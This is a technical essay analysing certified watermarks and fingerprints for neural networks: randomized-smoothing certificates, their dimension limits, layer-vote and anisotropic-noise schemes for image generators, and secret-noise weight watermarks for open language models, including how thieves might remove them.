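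In the CIFAR-10 experiments, Jiang and colleagues certified a matching rate of 100% for every change up to 1.25. With the median method, a large fraction of the triggers could fail beyond about 0.75. Jiang and colleagues followed Adi and colleagues in using 100 abstract pictures with random labels, while Bansal and colleagues gave all the triggers in a scheme the same label. Random labels probably make the mistakes of different copies less alike, which would let voting correct more of them. Both methods train the network on noisy weights, and Jiang and colleagues found that certified rates were much lower without this training.

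The median method can give a stronger guarantee than voting on some networks, although Jiang and colleagues call voting intrinsically more robust. Suppose that each of 100 triggers depends on its own direction in weight space, at right angles to all the others, and fails in 10% of the noisy copies. With σ = 1, each trigger has a radius of 1.28, so voting's certified matching rate drops from 100% to zero at that distance. But nearly all the noisy copies score close to 90%, so the median method can still guarantee about 84% at distance 2.

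The difference arises because the certified matching rate excludes every trigger that some change of length R could flip, even though a thief can apply only one change. In this example, a thief who used the whole distance on one trigger would leave the other 99 alone, and one who spread it across all 100 would move each very little. An owner who needs only 30% agreement might therefore get a longer radius from the median. Both methods can use the same noisy copies, so the owner could compute both certificates before choosing a verification rule, as long as this happens before any dispute.

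Jiang and colleagues used σ = 1 for their main results, but of the noise levels they tried for voting on watermarks, σ = 0.5 gave the largest certified rates. Weaker noise lowers the maximum certifiable radius, to about 1.56 at σ = 0.5, but the noisy copies of the network agree with one another more often. If all the wrong votes go to one label, the correct label for a trigger needs about 89% of the votes to certify a radius of 1.25 at σ = 1, and 99.4% at σ = 0.5. Which threshold is easier to reach depends on how well the network tolerates the noise.

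### Fingerprints tolerate much less noise

Voting can also certify a fingerprint, which the owner extracts from a finished network without changing its training. Jiang and colleagues tested fingerprints made up of inputs close to the boundary between two classes, together with the labels the network gives them. An independently trained network would probably have different boundaries and label many of these inputs differently.

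The network was not trained with noisy weights, and the inputs sit near a decision boundary, so strong noise would scramble their labels. Jiang and colleagues therefore used σ = 0.01 for fingerprints, a hundredth of the level they used for watermarks. With 10,000 noisy copies, the radius cannot exceed 3.1σ, or about 0.03, which is roughly one-fortieth of the 1.25 they reached with a watermark. Voting and the median gave comparable certificates for fingerprints.

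To make fingerprints more robust, Jiang and colleagues added two terms to the search for inputs. Both use the average output probabilities of 16 noisy copies of the network. One term penalizes an input if the intended label does not come first in that average, and the other penalizes it if the label's lead over the runner-up is too small. Adding these terms substantially raised the certified rates in a test at σ = 0.015. However, they cannot raise the limit set by the noise level, and the network's tolerance for noise still comes from ordinary training.

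### Scores of independently trained networks

A certified score of 51% or even 100% helps the owner only if networks not derived from the owner's score much lower under the same procedure. Jiang and colleagues checked this with 50 CIFAR-10 networks that they trained on half of the training data, starting from different random weights.

On the watermark triggers, the median matching rate of these networks was 12% with either method. The highest was 15% with voting and 16% with median smoothing. On fingerprints, the highest was 15% with voting and 14% with median smoothing. Without noise, the highest rate on the watermark triggers was also 15%, so adding noise to the weights hardly changed how innocent networks scored. A threshold of 30% would not have flagged any of the 50 networks.

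Fifty networks are too few to show that false accusations are very rare. If one independent network in twenty scored above 16%, a sample of fifty would include none of them about 8% of the time. The result also depends on the trigger labels being random, because a noisy copy that puts every picture in one class then matches only about 10% of them. An owner whose triggers all share one label would have to repeat the check.

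### Spreading a distance of 1 over eleven million weights

An L2 radius limits the total change but puts little restriction on how a thief distributes it. With a radius of 1, a thief can change one weight by almost 1 if the others stay fixed. If the thief changes all d weights by the same amount a, the L2 length is a√d. For eleven million weights, √d is about 3,317, so a can be at most about 1/3,317, or 0.0003.

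In the L∞ norm, the certificate covers every change in which no weight moves by more than 0.0003. The limit can't be higher because moving every weight by slightly more would take the model outside the certified L2 ball. Adam, the training algorithm that Bansal and colleagues used to simulate thieves, moves almost every weight by about the learning rate in its first step. At a learning rate of 0.001, that step is more than three times this limit.

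Small changes to every weight are common. For example, an owner or a thief may round the weights to a coarser grid to save storage. If the rounding errors are spread evenly, a grid spacing of 0.001 produces a change of L2 length 0.96, just inside the ball, and a spacing of 0.002 produces a change of length 1.9, which is outside it.

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) converts an L2 radius r into a radius of r/d^(1/2 − 1/p) in the Lp norm, for any p of 2 or more. The Lp norm adds up the pth powers of the absolute changes and takes the pth root, and L∞ is the limit as p grows. For p above 2, the radius shrinks as the number of weights, d, grows. For p below 2, the radius does not shrink, because an L2 radius of 1, for example, already covers every change whose L1 length is below 1.

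Gaussian noise suits the L2 norm in particular, but Kumar and colleagues proved that another kind of noise would hardly help as long as each coordinate gets its own independent noise from the same symmetric distribution. Their proof uses a function that depends only on the sum of all the coordinates. Independent noise partly cancels in a sum, so its standard deviation there is only σ√d, while an attacker who raises every coordinate by a moves the sum by ad. When a is σ/√d, the sum moves by a full standard deviation of the noise, whatever the shape of the noise distribution.

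For weights, other kinds of independent noise leave little room to improve on Gaussian noise. With σ = 1 and 90% of the noisy copies on the right side in a two-way vote, Gaussian noise certifies a change of up to 0.00039 in every weight. Kumar and colleagues' bound shows that no independent noise of the same strength can guarantee more than 0.00067 for every network with those vote shares. For uniform noise, the certified change in every weight is less than 0.0000004, because the noise fills a box around the weights, and two boxes shifted slightly along all eleven million axes barely overlap.

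In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) removed the assumption that the noise is independent. They proved that if a noise distribution gives an Lp guarantee with p above 2 for every classifier, the noise must be strong in 99% of the coordinates. For L∞, the average squared noise in these coordinates must grow in proportion to the number of coordinates.

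The sum of the weights again helps explain why. Noise that moves all the weights up or down together would spread the sum widely and hide the thief's change. But the thief can raise some weights and lower others in any pattern, and the noise has to hide every such change. Each pattern has a signed sum, which adds the weights the thief raises and subtracts the weights the thief lowers. The thief's change moves this signed sum by ad, so its squared spread has to be of order (ad)². Averaged over all patterns, the squared spread equals the total squared noise in the weights, so that total also has to be of order (ad)², which is a²d per weight.

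To cover changes of up to 0.01 in every weight of a model with eleven million weights, an owner using Gaussian noise and a 90% share of the votes would need a noise level of about 26. Bansal and colleagues failed to train at a noise level of only 1.5 with their usual settings.

When all the weights change, a given L2 radius allows less change per weight in a larger network. With a billion weights, a radius of 1 allows every weight to change by only about 0.00003. Noise-based certificates for classifiers have been obtained on much smaller networks, and *Cert-LAS* (2026), a paper on text-to-image generators, describes the existing methods as designed for small-scale classifiers.

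### The claim of mollifier smoothing

In *Dimension-independent Certified Neural Network Watermarks via Mollifier Smoothing*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2023) aim to remove this dependence on size. They say the method of Bansal and colleagues gives no meaningful certificate for p above 2 when a network has many weights. For their own method, they report a certified radius that does not depend on the number of weights, for every Lp norm from L1 to L∞.

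A mollifier is a smooth function that is positive near zero, is zero outside a bounded region and has a total area of 1. Averaging a function that has jumps or corners, with the mollifier as the weighting, gives a nearby function that has derivatives everywhere. Trigger-set accuracy is a function with jumps, because it changes abruptly whenever a trigger crosses from one class to another.

A mollifier is never negative and integrates to 1, so it is a probability distribution. Averaging with it is the same as adding random noise drawn from it, and the theorem of Blum and colleagues applies to every noise distribution. A fixed mollifier therefore cannot certify a fixed L∞ radius for all networks regardless of size. The radius can stay constant as the number of weights grows only if the mollifier gets wider or the guarantee uses another property of the network, such as a limit on how fast its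 score can change.

A wider bump means stronger noise, and the difficulty of keeping the watermark under strong noise already limits the Gaussian method. Relying instead on a property of the network would require the owner to prove that property separately for eleven million weights. The formula for the radius is "dimension-independent", but getting a large radius in practice still requires a network that meets the formula's conditions.

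Ren and colleagues also address the amount of computation that sampling requires. With 10,000 noisy copies and 100 triggers, each certification takes a million classifications, and verifying a suspect network takes another million. They replace the sampling with an approximation from the theory of partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as heat spread through space. The connection is classical for Gaussian noise, because averaging a function over increasingly wide noise is the same calculation as letting its values diffuse like heat. Like sampling, the approximation introduces an error. The owner can account for sampling error by subtracting a standard confidence bound from the radius, and the approximation needs an error bound too before its result counts as a certificate.

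### Limiting how many layers change

All of these guarantees assume a limit on how far the weights move. A certificate can instead limit how many parts of the network the thief changes, and allow any change to those parts. *FedGMark* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides such a certificate for watermarks in federated graph learning, where several participants train a shared network on graphs without pooling their data. A graph is a set of points joined by links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule.

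Their network consists of several independent submodels that each classify the input, and a majority vote decides the network's answer. Since the submodels share no layers, a thief who alters r layers can affect at most r submodels, even if the thief replaces all the weights in those layers with arbitrary numbers.

The certificate comes from counting votes. Each affected submodel can switch its vote from the owner's label to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by 2. The answer to a trigger is therefore safe against changes to r layers as long as 2r is smaller than the lead. If 16 submodels split 13 to 3, the lead is 10 and the label survives changes to any four layers. If all 16 agree, it survives changes to any seven. If there are only four submodels and all agree, it survives a change to any one layer, but changing a second could produce a tie.

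Yang and colleagues measured certified performance with 4 and with 16 submodels. More submodels allow a larger lead, but the amount of computation grows in proportion to their number. To tolerate seven altered layers instead of one, an owner needs a network that takes about four times as much computation.

This guarantee is stronger than a smoothed one in one respect. The certificate applies to the answers that customers see, because the vote is part of the network that the thief runs. An owner can therefore check the watermark through an online service, without adding noise or having access to the weights. The vote count is also exact, so the certificate has no sampling error. The guarantee holds only if the thief keeps the voting structure, because extracting one submodel and discarding the rest alters more than the certificate allows.

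Yang and colleagues criticize Bansal and colleagues for certifying a radius of only 1.2. Even that figure overstates the latter's main experiments, at σ = 1, where the certified score at 1.2 was at most 5%. But neither an L2 certificate nor a layer-count certificate covers every change the other does. Setting every weight in one layer to zero could move a network far outside an L2 ball of radius 1, yet it would count as only one changed layer. Fine-tuning usually adjusts every layer, so even one small step would exceed the layer limit, although the weights might still be inside the ball.

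## How has the guarantee been extended to image generators?

The noise-based certificates for classifiers all depend on counting labels. A text-to-image generator has no labels to count, because it outputs a picture, and a different one each time. *Cert-LAS* solves this by having a second model classify the pictures. It gives the first certified watermark for such generators and applies it to Stable Diffusion v1.4, an openly released model. The certified distance is roughly 0.015, much shorter than for classifiers.

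Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes the noise in small steps, guided by a text prompt. At each step, a network called the UNet predicts which part of the current picture is noise. In version 1.4 the UNet has 860 million weights, according to *SDXL* (2023), the paper on a later version. That is 78 times as many as in ResNet-18, so training under noise takes much more computation. Bansal and colleagues average 2,000 gradients for each trigger update, and with Stable Diffusion each of those gradients would have to pass through the larger network.

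Two earlier watermarks for image generators, WatermarkDM and SleeperMark, have no certificate. Both respond to a secret phrase in the prompt. WatermarkDM produces a fixed picture, while SleeperMark hides a string of bits in the output. Such phrases look odd in context. *Cert-LAS* scored prompts with the language model GPT-2 and found a suspicion score of about 96% for both methods' triggers, against 12.5% for the ordinary prompts that its own method uses.

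### Reading a label from a picture

*Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (2023) showed how to turn a diffusion model into a classifier. You add noise to a picture and have the model predict that noise, once with the prompt "a photo of a cat" and once with "a photo of a dog". The prompt that gives the smaller error describes the picture better. The error depends heavily on the particular noise added, so the test needs many repetitions. On ImageNet, the paper used 250 repetitions per class for each picture.

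If E(y) is the average squared error with prompt y, the probability of y is

p(y) = exp(−E(y)) / Σ exp(−E(y′)),

where the sum covers all the candidate prompts. Errors of 1.0 for "cat" and 0.8 for "dog" make "dog" 55% likely.

In *Cert-LAS*, the owner keeps a frozen diffusion model as a private classifier and fine-tunes the generator until its cat pictures get about 45% for "cat" and 55% for "dog". People still see cats, because a second term in the training objective penalizes differences in brightness, contrast and structure from the original model's pictures. To check a suspect, the owner generates pictures with the cat prompt and measures the share that the private classifier labels "dog". The share was 12.5% for the unmarked model and 100% for the watermarked one. (The paper's formulas use one symbol for both the prompt and the counted label, but these scores make sense only if the counted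 label is the wrong one.)

The watermark reduced picture quality only slightly. FID, which measures how much the statistics of generated pictures differ from those of real ones, rose from 25.2 to 25.9.

### More noise where fine-tuning moves the weights

As with classifiers, the owner certifies this score by adding Gaussian noise to the weights, but the noise level differs between layers. The owner first fine-tunes the model briefly and measures the root-mean-square change per weight in each layer. A layer's sensitivity is this change divided by the average over all layers. Each layer's noise level σ_l is proportional to its sensitivity, and the owner scales all the levels so that their mean square, taken over all the weights, equals 0.01². A "layer" can be as small as a single list of scaling factors.

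This allocation is useful only if the same layers move most regardless of the data a thief uses for fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on six datasets, including faces, landscapes and cartoons, and ranked the layers each time by how far they moved. For 78.6% of the layers, the rank differed between datasets by an average of no more than 50 places. The layers that moved most were mostly normalization weights, which rescale signals inside the network, and some of the cross-attention layers, which connect the text to the picture. The layers that encode how far the denoising has progressed moved very little. *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2022) had found that cross-attention layers change much more than the rest during fine-tuning, although they hold only 5% of the weights.

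To save computation, the owner starts with one noise sample per update and doubles the number at regular intervals up to a maximum. Early in training, different samples give nearly identical gradients, so averaging many of them helps little. The weight on picture quality increases on the same schedule. On four A100 graphics processors, the schedule reduced training time from 9.4 hours to 2.2. WatermarkDM took 3.2 hours and SleeperMark took 13.7.

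### Comparing the suspect with an unmarked model

The owner's claim rests on a comparison with a reference generator that has no watermark. Both models get the same kind of noise, and a paired t-test determines whether the suspect's score is significantly higher at the 5% level. With M noisy copies, N pictures from each and an upper bound ζ on the reference score, the suspect's score w has to satisfy

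√(MN) (w − ζ) > t √(w(1 − w) + ζ(1 − ζ)),

where t is about 1.66 for 100 pictures. Solving for w gives a threshold τ, which was 0.426 in the default setup. Most of the gap between this and the reference score of 0.125 allows for sampling error.

That allowance also protects unmarked models from being wrongly flagged, although it was not designed to. Of the unmarked models tested in *Cert-LAS*, ten scored at most 0.127, but the larger model SDXL scored 0.312. The allowance shrinks as the number of samples grows. If the owner knew that the reference score was exactly 0.125, the threshold for 100 noisy copies and 100 pictures would be 0.133, and the test would wrongly flag SDXL. Setting the threshold above the highest score among many unmarked generators would be safer, as Aiken and colleagues suggested for classifiers.

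The certificate gives a lower bound on the average score after a change to the weights, calculated from the whole distribution of the original scores. Choose score levels s₁ < s₂ < … < s_m, with s₀ = 0, and let P_j be the share of noisy copies that score at least s_j. Let r be the length of the change measured in units of the noise. The half-space argument applies to each level separately, and verification succeeds if

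Σ (s_j − s_{j−1}) Φ(Φ⁻¹(P_j) − r) > τ.

Suppose 99% of the noisy copies score at least 0.5 and 84% score 1. At r = 1, these shares can fall to 91% and 50%, so the average score is at least 0.5 × 0.91 + 0.5 × 0.50, or about 0.70. The bound falls to the threshold of 0.426 at r ≈ 1.9, where the certificate ends.

With 1,000 noisy copies and 95% confidence, the owner must subtract 3.9 percentage points from each share to allow for sampling error. This subtraction limits r to about 1.95 even if every copy scores 100%. Verification with 1,000 copies and 100 pictures from each took 22 hours. At that rate, the 10,000 copies typically used for classifiers would take about nine days and raise the limit only to 2.4.

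### From a ball to an ellipsoid

When every weight gets the same noise, the certificate covers a ball. With layer-specific noise, it covers every change for which

(‖δ₁‖/σ₁)² + (‖δ₂‖/σ₂)² + … + (‖δ_L‖/σ_L)² ≤ R̄²,

where δ_l is the change in layer l, L is the number of layers and R̄ is what *Cert-LAS* calls the normalized radius. This region is an ellipsoid, which is long in the layers with strong noise and short in those with weak noise.

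Suppose two layers of equal size have noise levels of 0.014 and 0.002, which have a mean square of 0.01². If R̄ is 1.48, a thief who changes only the first layer stays inside the region up to a distance of 0.0207. The limit is 0.0030 if the thief changes only the second layer. Uniform noise of 0.01 with the same R̄ would give a limit of 0.0148 in every direction.

Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *ANCER*, derived this shape for image classifiers with noise that varies from pixel to pixel. They note that the largest ball inside the ellipsoid has a radius of R̄ times the smallest noise level. Hong and Hong (2022), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing*, also obtained an L2 guarantee that depends only on the smallest noise level. In the example, the ball's radius is 0.0030, about a fifth of what uniform noise gives. Layer-specific noise therefore gives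 less protection against a thief who deliberately changes the layers that fine-tuning leaves unchanged.

The benefit against ordinary fine-tuning is also smaller than the stretched shape suggests, because fine-tuning moves all the layers at once. Suppose it moves the two layers in the ratio 7 to 1, matching their noise levels. The two terms in the sum are then equal, so the small movement in the quiet layer uses as much of the allowance as the large one in the active layer. The change reaches the boundary at a total L2 length of 0.0148, as it would with uniform noise and the same R̄. The same calculation works for any number of layers, as long as the change follows the measured sensitivities.

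Noise proportional to the square root of each layer's movement would extend the guarantee further in that direction, to a distance of 0.0185 in the example, with the same noise budget and R̄. With the published allocation, the gain along the typical fine-tuning path has to come from a larger R̄.

### What a normalized radius of 1.48 means in weight distance

*Cert-LAS* reports larger values of R̄ for its method than for a uniform-noise baseline. The researchers multiplied all the noise levels by a scale k of 1.0, 1.2 or 1.4. Their definition of R̄ already includes k, so R̄ always multiplies the original levels σ_l, whose root mean square is 0.01. This makes R̄ easy to convert to a weight distance when the change to the weights follows the measured sensitivities.

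| Noise scale k | R̄, layer-specific noise | L2 distance along the fine-tuning pattern | FID | R̄, uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.48 | 0.0148 | 25.9 | 0.81 |
| 1.2 | 1.68 | 0.0168 | 26.5 | 0.45 |
| 1.4 | 1.43 | 0.0143 | 27.0 | 0.00 |

The radius grows with the noise at first, then shrinks because the noisy copies keep the watermark less reliably. At k = 1.4, the share of pictures with the watermark label had fallen to 85%. The uniform-noise model hardly learned the watermark at that level. Its radii come from the formula for classifiers, not from the new theorem, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the noise allocation.

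According to the lay summary of *Cert-LAS*, nobody can erase the watermark as long as the tampering stays within "a measurable limit". In weight distance, this limit is 0.0148, about one-seventieth of the radius of 1 that Bansal and colleagues certified for classifiers. If a thief spreads a change of that size evenly over 860 million weights, each weight moves by 0.0000005, about 600 times less than in the classifier case.

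Even converting the model from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, a routine way to save memory, would probably move it beyond the certified distance. If most weights are around 0.01, where neighbouring 16-bit numbers are about 0.0000076 apart, rounding them would move the model by roughly 0.065, more than four times that distance. A first training step with the Adam algorithm at a learning rate of 0.00001, the rate the researchers used to measure layer sensitivity, would move the model by about 0.29.

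### Removal by fine-tuning

The watermark survived much larger changes in experiments. The main measure was the share of pictures that passed a sign test at a false-positive rate of one in a million. For each picture, the test compares the private classifier's confidence on the suspect model's output with its confidence on the reference model's output over repeated trials. If the two models behave alike, each trial is equally likely to go either way, so the probability that 20 out of 20 trials go in the expected direction is just below one in a million.

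After 2,000 steps of fine-tuning all the weights, the smoothed check detected the watermark in 99.1% to 100% of pictures, depending on the dataset, and the plain check detected it in 98.7% to 100%. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. After 2,000 steps of LoRA with the largest additions tested, detection was 100% with smoothing and 99.6% without. Smoothed detection was also 100% after fine-tuning with DreamBooth and Custom Diffusion, two methods for teaching a generator a new subject. On SDXL and Sana-1.6B, a generator with a different architecture, detection stayed at 98.8% or higher after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning all the weights.

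SleeperMark, which has no certificate, did nearly as well, scoring 98.4% to 99.5% after full fine-tuning on the same four datasets, while WatermarkDM fell to zero on all of them. The certificate therefore does not explain why a watermark survives fine-tuning, and changes this large are almost certainly outside the ellipsoid it covers.

The one-in-a-million figure assumes that an innocent suspect behaves like the reference model. The sign test responds to consistent differences in confidence, even ones as small as 0.5001 against 0.4999, so an unrelated generator whose cats look slightly more like dogs to the classifier could be wrongly flagged every time. For unmarked suspects, *Cert-LAS* reports only the label scores, not the results of this test.

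### Removal by optimized changes

The researchers attacked the watermark by training the marked generator so that the private classifier would label its cat pictures correctly again. They limited the L2 length of the change to the weights and ran comparable attacks on the other two methods. The table gives the detection rates at the same one-in-a-million level.

| L2 limit | Layer-specific noise, smoothed check | Same model, plain check | SleeperMark | WatermarkDM |
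|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 0% | 99.9% | 78.1% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 0% | 86.1% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 98.4% | 0% | 6.0% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 96.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The certificate's guarantee does not extend to any of the four limits. With R̄ = 1.48, covering every change of length 0.2 would require every noise level to be at least 0.135, but their root mean square is only 0.01. Along the fine-tuning pattern, the smallest limit is about 14 times the certified distance and the largest is 54 times. A particular change of length 0.2 could still lie inside the ellipsoid if the thief confined it to layers with exceptionally strong noise, but the attack did not do this.

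The smoothed results are therefore evidence about this particular attack. The noise has a standard deviation of only about 0.01 in any single direction, so a change of 0.8 in the worst direction could move the model by 80 standard deviations. The attack did not find such a direction, but it was apparently aimed at the plain weights, since its description mentions no noise. A thief who averaged gradients over noisy copies, as the owner does in training, might do better.

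Detection by the sign test also overstates how well the certified quantity held up, because the certificate concerns the share of "dog" labels, not small shifts in confidence. At a limit of 0.8, the label-based success rate was about 67%, down from 100% before the attack. That would still pass a threshold of 0.426, but by a much smaller margin than a reader would infer from the 96.5%.

### The suspect's weights and the secret classifier

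*Cert-LAS* assumes that a trusted authority obtains the suspect's weights, for example through a lawful request or from a platform that keeps copies, and runs the test without revealing the owner's private information. The choice of reference generator matters little. The marked model still scored more than 0.85 above the reference when the reference was SDXL or Z-Image.

The private classifier is much harder to replace. Five other classifiers, including three fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion v1.4, scored between 0.001 and 0.232 when used to read the mark, all below the threshold. An outsider with the wrong classifier therefore cannot detect the mark or use it to claim the model. In the main experiments, however, the "private" classifier was Stable Diffusion v1.4 itself, which anyone can download and a thief would naturally try first. An owner could instead fine-tune a classifier and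 keep it secret. The three fine-tuned versions failed to read the mark, which suggests that a thief would find such a classifier hard to imitate.

The guarantee holds inside the ellipsoid even if the thief has the classifier. Keeping the classifier secret is important for protecting against changes outside the ellipsoid, because the optimized attack used the classifier to find its changes.

If the authority cannot get the weights, the owner can still generate pictures through an online service and run the private classifier on them. This is the same plain check that fell to 0% after an optimized change of length 0.2, and it has no certificate. *Cert-LAS* still describes it as highly effective in practice, based on the fine-tuning results.

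## Can a secret change to the weights be guaranteed to survive without smoothing?

Smoothing certificates hold even against a thief who knows everything the owner knows, which is one reason their radii are small. A guarantee can cover a much larger distance if the thief lacks some information. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) proves such a guarantee for language models whose weights anyone can download. The owner adds secret random noise to some of the weights. To remove the watermark, a thief who cannot separate the noise from the original values has to change those weights far more than the owner did.

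These watermarks mainly serve to trace text back to a model. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A company that runs a model as a service can watermark the text by changing how its software picks tokens, but anyone who has the weights can run the model with ordinary software and skip that step. An open-weight model's watermark therefore has to be in the weights and show up in the text.

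### Noise on the output biases

The last layer of a language model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. A token's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit. The layer may also add a fixed number, called the token's bias, to each logit. Raising a token's bias by 0.6 multiplies its odds by e^0.6, or about 1.8, in every context.

Let w be the list of original biases, one for each of the n tokens. The owner draws a secret list Δ of n independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation ε (here a noise level, not a certified radius) and publishes the model with biases w + Δ. To check a suspect model with biases c, the owner computes the inner product (c − w)·Δ by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The original model scores 0 and the marked one scores ‖Δ‖², which is close to ε²n. The suspect passes if it scores at least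 τε²n, for a fraction τ that the owner chooses. The examples below use τ = ½.

This score is a linear function of the biases, so the owner can certify it without smoothing. A change of length r can lower the score by at most r‖Δ‖, and ‖Δ‖ is about ε√n, so every change shorter than ½ε√n leaves the suspect above the threshold. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that radius is 112ε, half the distance the owner moved the biases (224ε). No larger radius is possible, because a thief who knows w can move the biases straight back towards w and cross the threshold after 112ε.

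### The removal game

Christ and colleagues avoid this limit by restricting what the thief knows. They define removal as a game in which the owner draws Δ, adds it to the original biases w and hands over the result. The thief returns a new list of biases z, and wins if z fails the check and its loss of quality is acceptable. They define loss of quality as the L2 distance between z and w.

The thief sees the marked biases, w + Δ, but not w or Δ separately. The theorem assumes that the thief then regards the original biases as Gaussian, centred on the marked values with standard deviation ε for each token. Under this assumption, the thief's best guess at the original model is the marked model itself, and the original seems equally likely to lie in any direction from it.

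Theorem 1 then says that if the acceptable loss is εn/√(log n), every efficient thief has only a negligible chance of winning, meaning one that shrinks faster than any power of 1/n as the vocabulary grows. Embedding the mark takes a change of about ε√n. The logarithm in the paper is to base 2, so for 50,000 tokens log n is 15.6 and its square root is 3.95. The two distances are

- embedding: ε√n ≈ 224ε
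- removal: εn/√(log n) ≈ 12,700ε

and the second is 57 times the first.

The biases that pass the check fill a half-space. Its boundary lies between the original and the marked biases, perpendicular to the line joining them. The boundary is only 112ε from the marked biases, but the thief doesn't know in which direction. If the thief adds a change u, the score becomes ‖Δ‖² + u·Δ. Under the assumed belief, u·Δ is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation ε‖u‖, whatever direction the thief picks. In 50,000 dimensions, almost all of a change chosen without knowing Δ runs parallel to the boundary.

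The check fails only if u·Δ is below −25,000ε². If the thief's change has length 5,000ε, that threshold is five standard deviations below the mean, and the chance of failure is about 3 in 10 million. At 12,700ε, the threshold is only two standard deviations below the mean, and the chance is about 2.4%. "Negligible" describes what happens as n grows, and the proof covers changes shorter than εn/√(log n) by a factor that grows with n. For a vocabulary of realistic size, removal by luck starts to become plausible at roughly 12,700ε.

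The smoothing certificates guarantee that no change inside the ball removes the watermark. Under Theorem 1, many changes inside a much larger ball do remove it, but a thief with the assumed belief is very unlikely to find one.

### L2 distance as a stand-in for quality

Both results concern changes within a norm ball around the original biases, and the larger one is useful only if distance from those biases reflects how much the text has degraded. It often does. A change of 12,700ε spread evenly over 50,000 tokens moves each bias by 57ε. At ε = 0.6, a level that worked in the paper's experiments, each logit shifts by 34, which multiplies or divides a token's odds by hundreds of trillions. A model with random shifts of that size would write gibberish.

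Distance is also an unreliable measure of how much a change affects the model. Raising one token's bias by 50 moves the biases less than the owner's mark does (134 at ε = 0.6), yet the model would then write almost nothing but that token. Adding the same number to every bias can move them any distance without changing the probabilities. This defeats the published check, which also requires the suspect's biases to lie near the marked ones. In the proof, that limit is ½εn, or 25,000ε, and a thief can exceed it by adding 112ε to every bias. An owner could prevent this by subtracting the average bias before running the check.

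The limit is meant to prevent false accusations, but the proof that it does so mistakenly uses about ε²n² for the squared length of Δ. The paper's own formula for Gaussian vectors gives ε²n. The inner product still protects most innocent models. Biases chosen independently of Δ would pass with a probability of about 3 in 10 million at distance 5,000ε from w, and about one in six at distance 25,000ε.

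### If the thief can guess the original biases

The assumption about what the thief believes matters more than the choice of distance. A thief who knows w can remove the mark completely with a change of 224ε, which also restores the model's original quality.

Partial knowledge of the original biases also helps the thief. Suppose the thief can typically predict them to within s, for instance from how common each token is. The best guess at w then lies a fraction s²/(s² + ε²) of the way from the predicted values to the marked biases, and its expected score is the same fraction of the full score. If s equals ε, the expected score equals the threshold. If s is half of ε, the expected score is 20% of the full score. The guess is also closer to the original than the marked model is, at 100ε instead of 224ε, so the thief removes the mark and improves the model. The theorem's assumption holds only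 if the original biases are spread much more widely than the noise.

For most current models, guessing the original biases is trivial. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, note that no prominent open model has biases in its output layer. An owner who wants to use the scheme has to add them, so everyone knows the originals were zero, and the thief can switch the added layer off. *OpenMarkX* (2025) makes the same objection.

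Christ and colleagues accept that they must assume the thief lacks some knowledge. A thief who knew enough about good text could train a fresh model, and they cite earlier work showing that a strong enough attacker can remove any watermark from a language model. It is unclear whether real thieves know as little as the theorem requires, because ordinary training data contains information about how often each token should appear, and therefore about the original biases.

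### Finding the mark in text

If the owner has only text, the test adds up the secret noise values of the distinct tokens in it. Tokens with raised biases appear more often, so marked text tends to have a positive sum, while the sum for unrelated text averages zero. Under a second theorem, this test succeeds with overwhelming probability after an attack, but the theorem needs more assumptions than the first. The text must contain enough distinct tokens. At a fixed share of positions, many tokens must have had similar probabilities, and the attacked model's probabilities must not differ too much from the original's. The proof also replaces e^x with 1 + x, which is accurate for small biases but gives 1.6 instead of 1.8 for a bias of 0.6.

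The most restrictive assumption is that the thief changes only the biases. A real thief can change every weight, and can train the other layers to compensate for the noise while leaving the biases unchanged. Christ and colleagues argue informally that someone who removed the mark by changing other weights could use the resulting model to learn how to remove it by changing only the biases, so the broader attack should be no easier. They leave a formal treatment to later work. Even if the argument is right, fine-tuning on ordinary text gives a thief information that the assumed Gaussian belief excludes.

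### The experiments on OPT

Christ and colleagues tested the text detector on two open models, OPT-1.3B and OPT-6.7B. The models wrote stories, essays and code of up to 300 tokens. With ε at 0.5 or more, the test detected at least 80% of OPT-1.3B's marked responses. A simpler test, which counted tokens with raised biases but ignored how much each bias was raised, did considerably worse.

The simulated thief added fresh Gaussian noise to the biases of the larger model. Another language model, Mistral-7B Instruct, rated the text out of 100, and unmarked text averaged 60. When the thief's noise was as strong as the owner's, detection stayed above 80% for ε of 0.6 or more. When it was twice as strong as the owner's, the rating fell to zero at ε = 1, where the test still detected at least half of the responses. When it was five times as strong, the rating was close to zero for ε of 0.6 or more.

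These attacks move the biases by 224ε to 1,120ε, far less than the 12,700ε in the theorem, and they hardly affect the inner product with Δ. The text test weakened partly because the damaged models produced repetitive text, which left few distinct tokens to add up. Random noise is also about the least informed attack possible. It shows what happens to a thief who fits the theorem's assumption, but provides little evidence about one who trains the model on text.

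Christ and colleagues concede that the gap between embedding and removal is less impressive at practical settings than in the limit. Their upper bound on the share of marked texts that the test misses is e^(−ε⁴T), where T is the number of distinct tokens. At ε = 0.3, the bound is weak until T reaches about 125, and the vast majority of their responses had fewer than 100 distinct tokens. At T = 100, the bound is 44%.

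### GaussMark

*GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025) also hides a Gaussian change in the weights, but puts it in a matrix inside the network, which avoids adding a conspicuous new layer. The owner draws a secret matrix ξ, whose entries each have standard deviation σ, and adds it to the original weights θ.

To test a text y, the owner computes the gradient of its log-probability under the original model, written ∇log p(y). The gradient is the direction in which to move θ to make the text more likely. If the text came from the marked model, this direction should lean towards ξ. The test statistic is

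ψ = ξ·∇log p(y) / (σ‖∇log p(y)‖),

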